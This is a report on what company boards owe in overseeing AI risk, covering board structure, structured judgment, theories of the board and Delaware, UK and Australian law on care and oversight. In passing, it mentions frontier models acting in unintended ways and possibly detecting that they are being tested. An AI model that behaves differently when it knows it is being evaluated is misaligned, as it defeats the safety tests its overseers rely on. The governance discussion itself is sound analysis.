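# What company boards owe on AI risk: duties, structured judgment and how failures are assessed

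## What a board does and what structured judgment means

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company. It appoints and supervises management, the executives who run the business day to day, and it sets their pay and can dismiss them. When a company uses or builds artificial intelligence (AI), management chooses and operates the systems, and the board is accountable for whether management controls the risks. Few directors are AI specialists, so many of the demands they face from law, regulators and investors concern how they make decisions, including what they ask, what they read, whose objections they hear and what reasons they record.

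### Who sits on a board

American and British companies generally have a single board. The chief executive usually sits on it, sometimes with other executives, alongside non-executive directors, who do not manage the company. In some countries, a supervisory board of non-executives, often including employee representatives, oversees a separate board of executives. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, describes these systems in its *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023), which many governments use as a benchmark.

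Boards are small, and their members tend to be late in their careers. In *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones (2025) found that boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, typically have 10 to 12 directors. Their average age is almost 64. About one in four is a former chief executive, and about one in seven is a serving one. Recruitment is not changing this much. New directors were 60 on average, and 37% were current or former chief executives, according to the *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), an annual count by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart.

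It is harder to say how many directors understand AI. Tonello and colleagues report that S&P 500 companies now credit 44% of their directors with technology expertise, up from 20% in 2021, but the figures come from skills tables that companies fill in themselves, and "technology" covers much besides AI. In research cited in *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025), 63% of directors said that their board's expertise matched the company's most pressing issues, but only 43% of chief executives said the same.

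Board work is part-time. The board of Mitie, a British facilities company, normally meets six times a year, according to its *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2026). Directors have to fit their work on AI into a handful of meetings that also cover strategy, accounts, pay and acquisitions.

### What the board decides and what it delegates

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its corporate law matters well beyond the state. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" allow a board to delegate running the company to executives while keeping authority over them. The statute also requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot be one.

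The tasks the OECD assigns to boards include guiding strategy, approving budgets, overseeing large acquisitions, choosing and replacing the chief executive, and deciding how much risk the company will accept. British boards usually write down what they will not delegate. The *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), non-binding advice from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), recommends a formal schedule of these "reserved matters" so that everyone knows who is responsible for which decision. CAB Payments' *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2023) gives the same reason, stating that the board will delegate some responsibilities to management and must be clear about the ones it keeps.

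These schedules can be specific. Ashtead Technology's *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025) reserves for the directors any takeover offer for another company and any deal above £50,000 with a related party (an insider or someone close to one). The chief executive and finance chief may together approve small changes to the company's borrowing, but larger ones go to the board. Such limits work well for loans and takeovers but less well for AI, because software that decides every claim an insurer receives may cost less than a minor acquisition. A board may never get to decide whether to use such software unless it reserves decisions by their effect on customers or asks to see them.

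Boards also delegate to committees of their own members. Tonello and colleagues found an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and usually the controls behind them, at every company they covered. Nearly all had committees for pay and for nominating directors. Nearly half of financial companies have a separate risk committee. These are much less common elsewhere, where the audit committee generally oversees risk. Boards have no standard committee for overseeing AI. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned that role to a particular committee, according to *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

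A committee can give a subject more time than the full board can, but it does not relieve the other directors of responsibility. Delaware law lets a committee exercise most of the board's powers. Under the OECD principles, the whole board remains answerable for the outcome unless the law provides otherwise, and the FRC wants each committee to report back after every meeting.

Directors owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to be informed and diligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide for non-lawyers, includes under loyalty a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. A director who never took money improperly can therefore still breach the duty of loyalty by making no attempt to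 supervise.

If directors harm the company by breaching these duties, the claim against them belongs to the company, but the directors control whether it sues. A shareholder can get around this by bringing a derivative suit on the company's behalf, often against its own directors. Any damages normally go to the company. These suits are hard to win because courts start from a presumption in the directors' favour, called the business judgment rule.

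### Information from the people under supervision

Non-executive directors learn most of what they know about a company from its management. Before each meeting, executives send them the board pack, a set of papers they have written, selected and summarised. The OECD acknowledges that non-executives do not usually have the same access to information as key managers. This is awkward because the board relies on managers for most of the evidence it uses to judge their work.

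A board can make a poor decision without anyone lying to it. The FRC's risk factors for poor decisions include poor papers, short notice, reluctance to involve non-executives, and a habit of bringing matters to the board "for sign-off rather than debate". A paper on claims software might accurately report that the software has cut the average wait from nine days to one, but leave out how many customers gave up after a wrongful refusal, because no one had counted them.

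Directors depend on others for information, and the Delaware Code protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from properly chosen experts. But the State of Delaware adds that directors should critically review what management gives them. The usual remedy for relying too heavily on management is a second source of information. The OECD recommends that directors have direct access to the internal auditor and the head of risk, as well as outside advice at the company's expense.

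AI may itself become such a source. Bafus, Bell and Grasso, in *AI in the Boardroom*, a law firm's guide, think AI tools could shift the balance of information towards the board, provided the board protects confidential and legally privileged material. That seems right where a tool can search the company's own records or outside data. A director who uses one only to summarise the board pack still relies on the information management selected.

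### The three lines model

Many companies sort the people who handle and report on risk into three "lines", a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. The first line is operating staff, who run the business and are responsible for the risks that come with it. The second is risk and compliance staff, who contribute expertise, monitor risk and question how the first line manages it. The third is internal audit, which independently checks whether the other arrangements work. All three lines work at the same time, not in sequence.

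At an insurer that automates claims decisions, the claims department and its engineers would run the software and correct its mistakes. Risk specialists would test it for errors and bias, and compliance staff would compare its refusals with insurance law. Internal auditors would then check whether that testing took place and whether anyone acted on the results.

For a board, each group's independence from management matters most. According to the IIA, risk and compliance staff are never fully independent of management, even where they also report to the directors. Internal audit answers to the board, which approves its plan, hires and fires its head, and can meet that person without executives present. It is non-executives' main internal source of information that management does not control, but it is of little use on AI if the auditors cannot test the software.

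The IIA's *Statements of Position* page presents a revised version of the Three Lines Model, published on 8 July 2026, with boards as its primary audience. Mims (2026), in an accounting firm's summary titled *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged. Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that information security staff both run controls and challenge other people's, so they belong in two lines at once. Marks also asks what board decision the model changes. This objection is strong if the model is used as a map of departments, but weaker if a director uses it only to ask which of the three groups wrote a reassuring report on the claims software.

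### Companies that use AI and companies that develop it

The board of an insurer that automates claims and the board of a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models (a frontier AI developer) both oversee AI, but they face rather different problems.

The insurer's board decides whether to use an AI system in an existing business. Holly Gregory, a corporate governance lawyer writing in 2023, lists the main risks for such companies: biased data, faulty algorithms, privacy violations, security breaches and disputes over who owns the data. She adds that a company is exposed whether it built the system, licensed it or acquired it by buying another firm. For the insurer, this means wrongful refusals, unequal treatment of customers, penalties from regulators, and dependence on a supplier that may change the model with little warning. Most of these harms affect the company's own customers,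 and many show up in complaints and appeals. If the system performs badly, the insurer can return to human claims handlers, at some cost.

A frontier developer's board has to consider whether the company should train a more powerful model, use it internally or release it. The main risks are that people use the model for serious harm, such as cyberattacks or making weapons, that the model acts in ways its developers did not intend and fail to detect, that someone steals it, and that competition pushes the company to release it before testing is finished. Much of the damage would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. The board may have no long record of similar cases to learn from, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back. Directors also depend more on management, because the staff who built the model often design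 its safety tests.

Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a stated limit. An insurer that uses AI has no direct equivalent, but it has insurance law, a regulator and years of data on claims decided by people. Advice written for companies that use AI therefore only partly applies to developers.

### Structured judgment

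Structured judgment means reaching a decision by a procedure fixed beforehand. The phrase is descriptive, not a legal term, and no court asks whether a board "used structured judgment". Structured judgment has six parts. Suppose the insurer's management wants software to refuse some water-damage claims without a person reading them.

1. A defined question: the chair asks the directors whether the software may refuse claims below £5,000 on its own, and not whether they support "the AI programme".
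2. Criteria set in advance: before the trial begins, the board fixes the highest rate of wrongful refusals it will accept and the widest gap it will tolerate between groups of customers.
3. Separate assessments: each director reads the trial results and writes down a view, with reasons, before hearing what the others think.
4. Organised challenge: the chair gives one director the job of arguing against approval, with an outside actuary to help.
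5. Recorded reasons: the minutes set out what the board decided, which evidence it relied on, and why it overrode the objections that it overrode.
6. A trigger for review: the board agrees to reopen the decision if customers win more than 3% of appeals in any quarter, or if the supplier replaces the model.

Most of this is familiar advice. For significant decisions, the FRC suggests a devil's advocate or an independent report, and minutes that record the issues raised and the reasons for the decision. It also has boards ask whether they have a clear idea of the success criteria, and says they may find it useful to review a big decision once it has taken effect. But the FRC's passage on decision-making does not ask directors to form their views separately before they talk, and it leaves the later review to the board's discretion. A trigger commits the board to a review before anyone has a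 stake in defending the result.

The procedure takes time, so a board that meets six times a year can use it for only a few decisions. Directors can also go through all six steps without thinking, or set criteria that they already know the software will meet.

### Expectation, effect and failure

Three questions about boards are easy to confuse: what people expect boards to do, whether doing it improves decisions, and how anyone establishes afterwards that a board failed. Answering one does not answer the others. The insurer's directors might fully follow their regulator's guidance, approve software that later refuses thousands of valid claims, and still have a good defence in court, because the duty of care concerns how they made the decision rather than its outcome.

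Statutes, regulators' rules, governance codes and professional guidance show what people expect of boards, but not whether meeting those expectations works. The FRC's recommendation to use a devil's advocate, for example, is not evidence that using one helps. The most direct evidence of what works comes from experiments that compare structured with unstructured judgment, though few involve real boards. Surveys and company disclosures show how common a practice is, not whether it is effective.

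Evidence about failure comes from court judgments, official inquiries, governance ratings and shareholder votes. Lawsuits and inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, so judges and investigators already know the outcome when they read the minutes, and they rarely examine boards that were just as careless but avoided harm. Case studies bear on all three questions because they can trace what a board knew and did month by month. But each covers a single company, and outsiders seldom see the papers prepared for the board.

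## Why judgment is said to be the board's main task

The argument that judgment is a board's main task starts with directors' limits. They work part-time and know less about the company than its managers do, and few of them could run or repair an AI system. An insurer's directors, for example, will not write better claims software than its engineers or find the software's faults sooner than its testers.

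Directors hold powers that nobody else in the company has. They can choose and dismiss the chief executive, reject a major decision, refuse to fund a project, or demand more evidence before they vote. Each of these powers involves deciding whether to approve, reject or postpone something. On this argument, directors therefore contribute mainly through the quality of their judgment.

The earlier steps don't fully support that conclusion. A board might do most of its good by deterrence, if a chief executive drops a reckless plan for fear that directors would reject it. Or the board's choices might depend far more on who the directors are than on how they deliberate. Three older theories of the board each support part of the argument.

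### Separating decisions from their control

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) asked why organisations survive when the people making the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the results and rewarding or penalising those responsible (monitoring). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

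The owner of a small firm can do all four, because the owner pays for any mistake. In a large company, the knowledge needed for decisions is spread among many employees and is hard to pass on, so it makes sense for those employees to propose and carry out plans. But they are spending other people's money, and the shareholders are too numerous to check on them. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that such organisations survive by giving control over decisions to people other than those who propose and carry them out. At the top, this control always belongs to some form of board, which ratifies and monitors the important decisions.

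For AI, this means the people who propose and run a system should not be the only ones who decide whether it goes live or judge how well it is working. Fama and Jensen mention a similar rule from auditing, that whoever sends bills should not also record customers' payments. At a frontier AI developer, the team that trained a model would not decide alone whether it had passed its safety tests.

The theory also depends on how directors get their information. Fama and Jensen expected several top managers to sit on the board, so that directors could hear from each about the others' proposals and performance. They also expected the board to seek junior managers' views of their superiors. But the chief executive is now the only insider on most boards, according to FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*. Unless directors seek other accounts, they may hear about an AI project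 only from the executive with the most at stake in it.

Fama and Jensen were explaining how companies protect shareholders, who receive whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. If criminals use a frontier model to shut down a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the developer. Its board could fully separate management from control and still approve the release, because the expected profit exceeded the expected cost to the company. The argument from survival is also weak here. Companies with poor controls over ordinary spending may fail, but dangers that have not yet occurred have not eliminated the companies that control them poorly.

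### The monitoring board

Melvin Eisenberg, an American law professor, reached a similar view of the board by comparing the law with what directors did. In the law's account, which he called the "received legal model", the board selected the officers, set policy and managed the business. Eisenberg found that it normally did none of these things. Directors relied on information from the executives they were supposed to be judging, and from accountants who depended on those executives.

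Eisenberg's book *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976) collected articles he had published over the previous seven years. He wanted to give boards a job they could do, which was to choose the chief executive, monitor the results and replace that person if the results were poor. That job required directors independent of the executives and information the executives did not control.

On this view, directors judge people and results more than technology. The insurer's board would ask whether the chief executive's record on wrongly refused claims was acceptable, and act if it was not, but it would not assess the claims software. That could work for an insurer, which sees complaints and appeals within months. It is less suited to a frontier developer, where the first clear evidence of poor management might be a catastrophe.

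Eisenberg's model also does not settle whose interests the board should protect. Soderquist's *Book Review* (1977) praised Eisenberg's rigour but objected to his reliance on shareholders, who mostly wanted profits. Soderquist proposed giving workers, customers, local communities and the general public a legal right to have the company consider their interests, and to sue if it did not. The objection matters more for AI than for most businesses of the 1970s, because so much of the possible harm falls on outsiders.

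### Why a group has the final say

Fama and Jensen thought that putting a group at the top helped keep management and control separate. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge made the fullest case for a group in *Why a Board?* (2002). Companies run mostly on authority, with superiors giving orders to subordinates, but the board at the top is a committee that works mainly by consensus. Bainbridge explained this with laboratory experiments in which groups often made better decisions than individuals, under conditions he thought resembled a board's. He argued that most of the legal formalities about how boards meet and vote fit the research on good group decisions. He also thought that courts defer to directors partly because judges could harm a board's teamwork.

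CNNMoney's *Still wondering what corporate boards are good for* (2006) quotes his conclusion that groups are better than individuals at "critical evaluative judgment". That describes the work of a board deciding whether test results justify releasing a model, though not the work of a team inventing one. It is also a reason not to leave the release decision to a founder or to the one director who understands the technology.

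The law professor Frank Gevurtz, cited in CNNMoney's *Is corporate governance really broken?* (2006), replied that top management is the group that makes the decisions in most large companies. If groups decide better, a company could rely on its executive committee. This is a good objection to Bainbridge's argument taken alone, but Fama and Jensen answer that the executives would be approving their own proposals. The two theories work better together, because Bainbridge's explains why several people should decide and Fama and Jensen's explains why those people should not all be managers.

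Groups have weaknesses too. As a counterpoint to Bainbridge, CNNMoney cites an experiment described by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people who already leaned the same way became more extreme after talking to one another. Board members who already favor AI might likewise favor it more strongly after a meeting.

### The objection that boards cannot process enough

All three theories assume that directors can absorb enough information to use their powers sensibly. In *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and colleagues (2016) doubt this. They assume that directors are qualified and motivated, which sets aside the usual explanations for failure, such as laziness and friendship with the chief executive. They review research on how directors obtain, process and share information, and conclude that effective, continuous monitoring is unlikely in most large companies.

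They identify ten barriers:

- Directors usually have other jobs, which may be demanding, complex and quite unlike the business they oversee.
- The board as a group may be too large, meet too rarely, or have members too different from one another to share information easily. It may also have a habit of deference or a very powerful chief executive.
- The company may be so large or complicated that no part-time group could follow it.

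Some companies may therefore be "too big to monitor". Boivie and colleagues think the barriers are often to blame for scandals that people attribute to directors neglecting their duty. Aguilera says in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* that she and her colleagues do not believe boards are "naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent". If they are right, replacing the directors after a failure may achieve little, because the new ones will face the same limits.

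*Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016), a post on the economist's blog Conversable Economist, concludes from the review that somewhat better monitoring by boards is still worth having, but that society should also rely on auditors, regulators, lenders, unions and the press.

The review synthesizes other people's studies, and a barrier can make monitoring harder without making it impossible. Its conclusion also concerns only continuous monitoring. Boivie and colleagues suggest that researchers should think of boards as sources of advice and as bodies that step in for "punctuated events" such as replacing a chief executive or deciding on a merger. Much of the argument for judgment therefore still holds, because if directors cannot watch everything, it makes sense for them to concentrate on making a few large decisions well.

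But AI risks do not always arise from large decisions. The insurer's board may approve its claims software in March, after which the supplier updates the model, customers start making different kinds of claims, and staff stop checking the refusals. Nobody would naturally bring any of these changes to the board. Sadowsky (2026), in *Boards were built for a vertical world. Risk has gone horizontal*, makes a similar point about boards that meet quarterly while AI systems keep changing. She doubts that longer agendas and broader expertise will be enough, because the limit may be how many subjects directors can think about.

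### Whether structure eases the limits

A defender of structured judgment can reply that directors do not need to process everything if a good procedure directs them to what matters. *Board Overload*, by the legal scholars Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), helps to test this reply by distinguishing information overload, when directors cannot absorb their board papers, from agenda overload, when the board lacks time to discuss everything together, however well each member has prepared.

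Directors have too little time to read closely what they are given. Shapira and colleagues cite an industry study in which directors of large companies received board packs of about 600 pages and spent three to four hours reading them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. Structured judgment should help. A director of the insurer who already knows the question and the highest acceptable rate of wrongful refusals can go straight to the pages that report the actual rate. Writing down a view before the meeting also makes it harder to skim the papers and then adopt a colleague's view.

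Structure does less to make room on the board's agenda. S&P 500 boards met 7.7 times on average in 2024, slightly less often than a decade earlier. At the 24 largest companies in the index, Shapira and colleagues counted about 38 board and committee meetings a year in 2015 and about 35 in 2023. Lockheed Martin gave its governance committee oversight of environmental and social issues in 2018, but the committee still met four times a year. These counts leave out informal calls between meetings. Shapira and colleagues know of no statistics on such calls and doubt that they solve the problem, since directors make no formal decisions on them.

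A careful procedure uses more of this limited time than a quick approval. Boards may also spend the time on the wrong subjects. Shapira and colleagues describe "defensive agenda-setting", in which directors add items to protect themselves from lawsuits and criticism, at the expense of more important ones. An annual presentation on "responsible AI" could easily become such an item, while nobody asks about the software that is refusing claims.

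Committees and specialist directors are the usual remedies, and both have drawbacks. About 15% of S&P 500 companies have a technology committee. A committee can study a subject properly but still fail to tell the full board what it learns. At the software supplier SolarWinds, for example, a committee did not raise cybersecurity with the full board in the two years before a major breach. An AI specialist may understand the board papers better than the other directors, who may then stop asking questions.

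The trigger for review is the part of structured judgment that helps most with the agenda. The insurer's directors can leave water-damage claims alone as long as customers win no more than 3% of their appeals. The trigger also partly answers Boivie and colleagues, because staff or software can watch the figure continuously when directors cannot. It works only if the board has chosen the right figure and someone measures it honestly. A board that sets fifty triggers will again have too much on its agenda.

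So the reply works for individual decisions but does not tell directors which decisions deserve this treatment. Whoever sets the agenda largely determines that. Many American boards chaired by an executive appoint a lead independent director to coordinate the non-executives, but Shapira and colleagues report that companies commonly let this person advise on the agenda but not approve it. They mainly recommend that regulators stop requiring boards to deal with particular subjects and let each company decide what its directors discuss. A new rule that every board must oversee AI would therefore take attention away from some other subject, even if AI deserved it.

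### Whether AI narrows the information gap

A main premise of the argument for judgment is that directors depend on management, and AI may be changing that. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, expect AI to reduce the information gap between directors and managers by helping directors search and combine company and public data. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, agrees, and suggests that investors and courts may start to judge directors on what they could have found out with the tools available. She expects companies to value directors less for what they know and more for how they think. If she is right, judgment becomes more important as information becomes easier to get. But Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards, and her article predicts this change without testing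 it.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) reaches a much less hopeful conclusion from a mathematical model. The model belongs to a line of work, including Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, in which a chief executive has to decide how much to tell the board. Sharing a problem brings better advice, but it may also lead directors to think less of the chief executive.

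In Ferreira and Li's model, the chief executive has an AI adviser. Because the chief executive can get good advice in private, he or she has less reason to be open with directors. Companies respond by making their boards less independent, so that the chief executive has less to fear from talking to them. These friendlier boards monitor less and dismiss fewer chief executives. Companies can also pay chief executives less because the job is safer. Directors' own use of AI undoes some of the damage but does not restore monitoring to its efficient level.

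The model shows what would happen if chief executives and companies behaved as it assumes, not how often they do. Still, it points to a problem that optimists tend to overlook, because the two sides are partly discussing different information. An AI tool can find a pattern in 40,000 complaints if the board has access to them, but it cannot find a chief executive's private, unwritten doubts about a supplier. AI could therefore let directors look up more for themselves while executives choose to tell them less.

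More information also makes more work for directors. According to a note in an article published by Cutter, directors spent longer preparing when companies greatly increased the flow of information to their boards, because everyone expected them to know more. The note contrasts this with software vendors' promises of instant preparation. Larcker and colleagues write in *How AI Could Reshape the Boardroom* (2025) that directors with this much access may also start to manage the company instead of overseeing it.

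Shapira and colleagues compare AI monitoring to adding lanes to a motorway when the queue is at the toll booth. The system will report more possible problems, but the board will have no more time to discuss them. Once a warning has reached the directors, a shareholder may sue them for ignoring it. If the directors set the system to report only the worst cases, the shareholder may challenge the threshold instead.

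### Whether an AI could replace directors

An AI that can read every paper and has no need to please the chief executive might seem better suited to the job than a tired director with 600 pages to read. A few organisations have tried giving AI the job. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes how Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board in 2025. The fund's chief executive said SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, and the fund has kept SKAI on the board as a pilot. Delaware law would not allow such an appointment.

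Most boards that use AI give it a smaller role. Birchall reports that a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI to argue against every deal, which spares people an awkward argument. This resembles the organised challenge in structured judgment, but it may work less well if directors find it easier to ignore a machine than a visibly worried colleague.

Jørgensen argues for human directors because questions of ethics and competing interests call for judgment, not computation. This argument is weak, since AI models can already discuss such questions at length, and experiments would be needed to tell whether they do so as well as directors. A better reason is that a bot cannot be personally responsible in law, as Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall in an interview.

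Fama and Jensen thought outside directors had a reason to do the job properly because their careers depended on their reputations as good judges of decisions. An AI system has no career, so it lacks that incentive. Relying on AI could also weaken the separation of management from control. If executives use a model to write a proposal and the board relies on the same model to assess it, both may miss the same fault. Mark Freebairn of the recruitment firm Odgers similarly told Birchall that boards could fall into a new kind of groupthink by leaning on a tool that few of their members understand.

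### Expertise, contacts and independence

Others think that a board's value lies mainly in who its members are. Shapira and colleagues describe how this debate developed in the United States. Early critics blamed board failures on directors being too close to the chief executive, so companies filled their boards with outsiders. When complaints continued, critics pointed to the outsiders' lack of knowledge, and companies began recruiting specialists in cybersecurity, climate and AI. Neither change has ended the complaints. Shapira and colleagues conclude that boards mainly lack time, though boards might have performed worse without these changes.

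Independence is easiest to reconcile with the argument for judgment, because stock exchanges already treat it as a means to good judgment. According to *The Role of the Decision Quality Officer*, an article in the *Rutgers Business Review*, NASDAQ does not count directors as independent if they have a relationship that would "interfere with the exercise of independent judgment". But a director with no ties to management can still be badly informed or too polite to object. And if Ferreira and Li are right, greater independence may make a chief executive less willing to share information.

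Directors' contacts matter when a company needs something it cannot easily buy. Boivie and colleagues include connections and expert advice among the most useful things a board can offer. A director who knows the leading safety researchers could help a young AI developer find independent testers, or hear about a new kind of attack before its own staff do. This helps management do its job, but it does not check whether management is doing it well.

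The most serious objection is that good judgment can require expertise. A director who knows nothing about AI can ask whether a model passed its safety tests, but may not know to ask whether the model could tell that it was being tested. Following the six steps of structured judgment would not reveal the omission, because someone has to know enough to choose the question and the criteria. Shapira and colleagues reply that generalists, especially former chief executives, are probably better than specialists at weighing one risk against another, and that boards may gain more from training the directors they have. That seems reasonable for an insurer, which can hire an actuary or an outside engineer to question its claims software. It is less convincing for a frontier developer, because nearly all of its most important decisions depend on technical evidence, and its own staff may include many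 of the people best qualified to interpret that evidence.

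## What company law requires, and whether AI changes it

Company law requires directors to inform themselves, act honestly and make some effort to supervise, but it does not require them to judge well. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, an online textbook, separates the standard of conduct (what directors ought to do) from the standard of review (the test a judge applies when somebody sues). The standard of review is usually easier to meet, and in Delaware it always is. A board can therefore skip most of the steps of structured judgment when it decides about AI and still win in court.

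### Careless decisions

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, judges presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company (*Aronson v. Lewis*, 1984). A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal interest in the decision or did not inform themselves. The directors then generally have to prove that the decision was entirely fair. Otherwise, the judge leaves the decision alone unless it had no rational business purpose.

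The rule covers a board's decisions, including a decision to do nothing, but not its failure to consider a matter. If the insurer's directors discuss whether staff should check the software's refusals and decide against it, the rule applies. If they never find out that the software refuses claims, they have made no decision for the rule to cover, and a shareholder would sue them for poor oversight instead.

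Uninformed directors lose the presumption only if they were grossly negligent, which Delaware judges describe as reckless indifference or conduct beyond the bounds of reason. The best-known example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. He called a board meeting for the next day, where he spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement, but they approved the sale after two hours. Nobody accused them of fraud or self-dealing. The Delaware Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent, because they did not know what the company was worth and had not tried to find out.

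The insurer's board would come close to this if it approved the claims software after a supplier's demonstration, without asking for an error rate. But Trans Union's directors were selling the whole company, and a judge might expect much less preparation for a software contract.

Directors today would probably pay nothing for the same mistake. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies adopt a charter clause that removes directors' liability for damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies now have one. Archer's *Delaware now allows a corporation to protect its officers from personal liability* (2022), a law firm's note, lists what the clause cannot cover, including breaches of loyalty, acts in bad faith and knowing violations of the law. Since August 2022, companies have been able to extend the clause to senior officers, but officers remain liable for claims that belong to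 the company, including those brought in derivative suits.

The clause removes only damages, so a judge can still block a deal before it closes if directors were grossly negligent in approving it. Delaware also protects some deals in which an executive has a conflict of interest, if disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) describes a board that may have lost this protection. Its directors took no steps to stop a deeply conflicted insider from leaking confidential information to the buyer, a failure the judge called "so extreme" that gross negligence was conceivable.

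### Failures of oversight

Shareholders who want directors to pay for poor supervision therefore usually rely on the oversight duty, which is part of loyalty. Its other name comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach it in two ways:

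- They utterly fail to set up any system for reporting or controlling risks.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, or consciously disregard the red flags it produces.

Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence does not meet this standard.

The insurer's directors may therefore owe no damages if they approve bad software without reading the test results, but they may owe a great deal if they learn that it is illegally refusing valid claims and leave it running, because no charter clause can excuse bad faith. Bad faith is very hard to prove, however. Hill (2026), in *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, repeats a famous description of an oversight claim as "the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. In *In re ProAssurance Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*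 (2023), which concerned an insurer's reserves, the judge wrote that oversight claims "should be reserved for extreme events".

*Stone* shows how much failure the law tolerates. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff did not report suspicious transactions. Its directors still won because the bank had a compliance programme that reported to them, and the programme's failure did not prove that they had acted in bad faith. A token system may protect directors less where AI is a mission-critical risk, because the Delaware Supreme Court has expected boards to monitor such risks themselves since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

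Because these cases depend heavily on what directors knew, they often begin with a shareholder's request to inspect the company's records. According to *Operational AI Washing*, a guide by the law firm Akerman, plaintiffs first examine the board's own record, including what management told directors about the company's progress in using AI.

### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if the profits would exceed the fines. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, wrote that a director who does this is disloyal to the company. His opinion, *In re Massey Energy* (2011), concerned a coal company with a long record of safety violations. Directors have far more freedom to take lawful risks, including ones that turn out terribly.

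The main authority for that freedom is *In re Citigroup* (2009). The bank had lost billions of dollars on securities backed by risky American mortgages. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored red flags, such as failing mortgage lenders and public warnings about the housing market. The judge, William Chandler, dismissed the oversight claim. Earlier cases had concerned employees' fraud or lawbreaking, he wrote, whereas these shareholders wanted to hold directors liable for failing to see how risky an investment was. Taking such risks was Citigroup's business, and punishing directors for taking too much risk would mean judging business decisions in hindsight, which the business judgment rule exists to prevent.

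Delaware rulings differ slightly on when directors can be liable for failing to act. Under *ProAssurance*, directors who have a reporting system are liable only if they consciously disregard a violation of "positive law", meaning law actually in force. The Delaware courts' August 2026 ruling on Boeing mentions the possibility that warnings of "a risk of serious corporate trauma" could also trigger a duty to act, but adds that directors are not liable merely because a general risk came true. According to a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the ruling protects good-faith judgments about risk.

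### Releasing a dangerous but lawful model

Suppose a frontier AI developer's tests show that a new model makes it much easier to break into hospital networks. No statute forbids its release. The directors read the results and hear the safety team's objections, then approve the release because a rival is about to publish a similar model.

In Delaware, the directors would probably avoid liability. They informed themselves, so the business judgment rule would protect their decision. They also had a reporting system and considered its warning before accepting the risk. Under *Citigroup*, a judge would be reluctant to call this bad faith, even if a month later criminals used the model to shut down a dozen hospitals.

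Shareholders' best argument rests on the words "corporate trauma", since an attack on that scale might bring ruinous lawsuits or persuade a government to close the developer down. The minutes would help the directors by showing that they took the danger seriously, but would also help the shareholders by showing that the directors knew about it. Harm to the hospitals alone would not be enough, because Delaware directors must promote the company's value for its stockholders, and harm to outsiders counts mainly through its effect on the company. If the hospitals lost $5 billion and the developer lost nothing, its shareholders would have no loss to recover.

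A public benefit corporation, a form of company that some AI developers have chosen, is a partial exception. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so the hospitals still could not. Shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

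The directors are protected from liability only if the release is lawful. If a statute required the developer to follow its own published safety framework, and the directors knowingly approved a release that violated the framework, they could no longer rely on *Citigroup*. A new safety law can therefore change directors' duties even if it doesn't mention directors.

### Reasonable care in Australia and the United Kingdom

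Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 and section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 require directors to exercise reasonable care. Both tests are objective, so a director who honestly did their best can still fail them.

| | Delaware | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of care | Gross negligence | What a reasonable person would do as a director of that company with the same responsibilities | What a reasonably diligent person would do with the knowledge and skill the role calls for, and any more that the director has |
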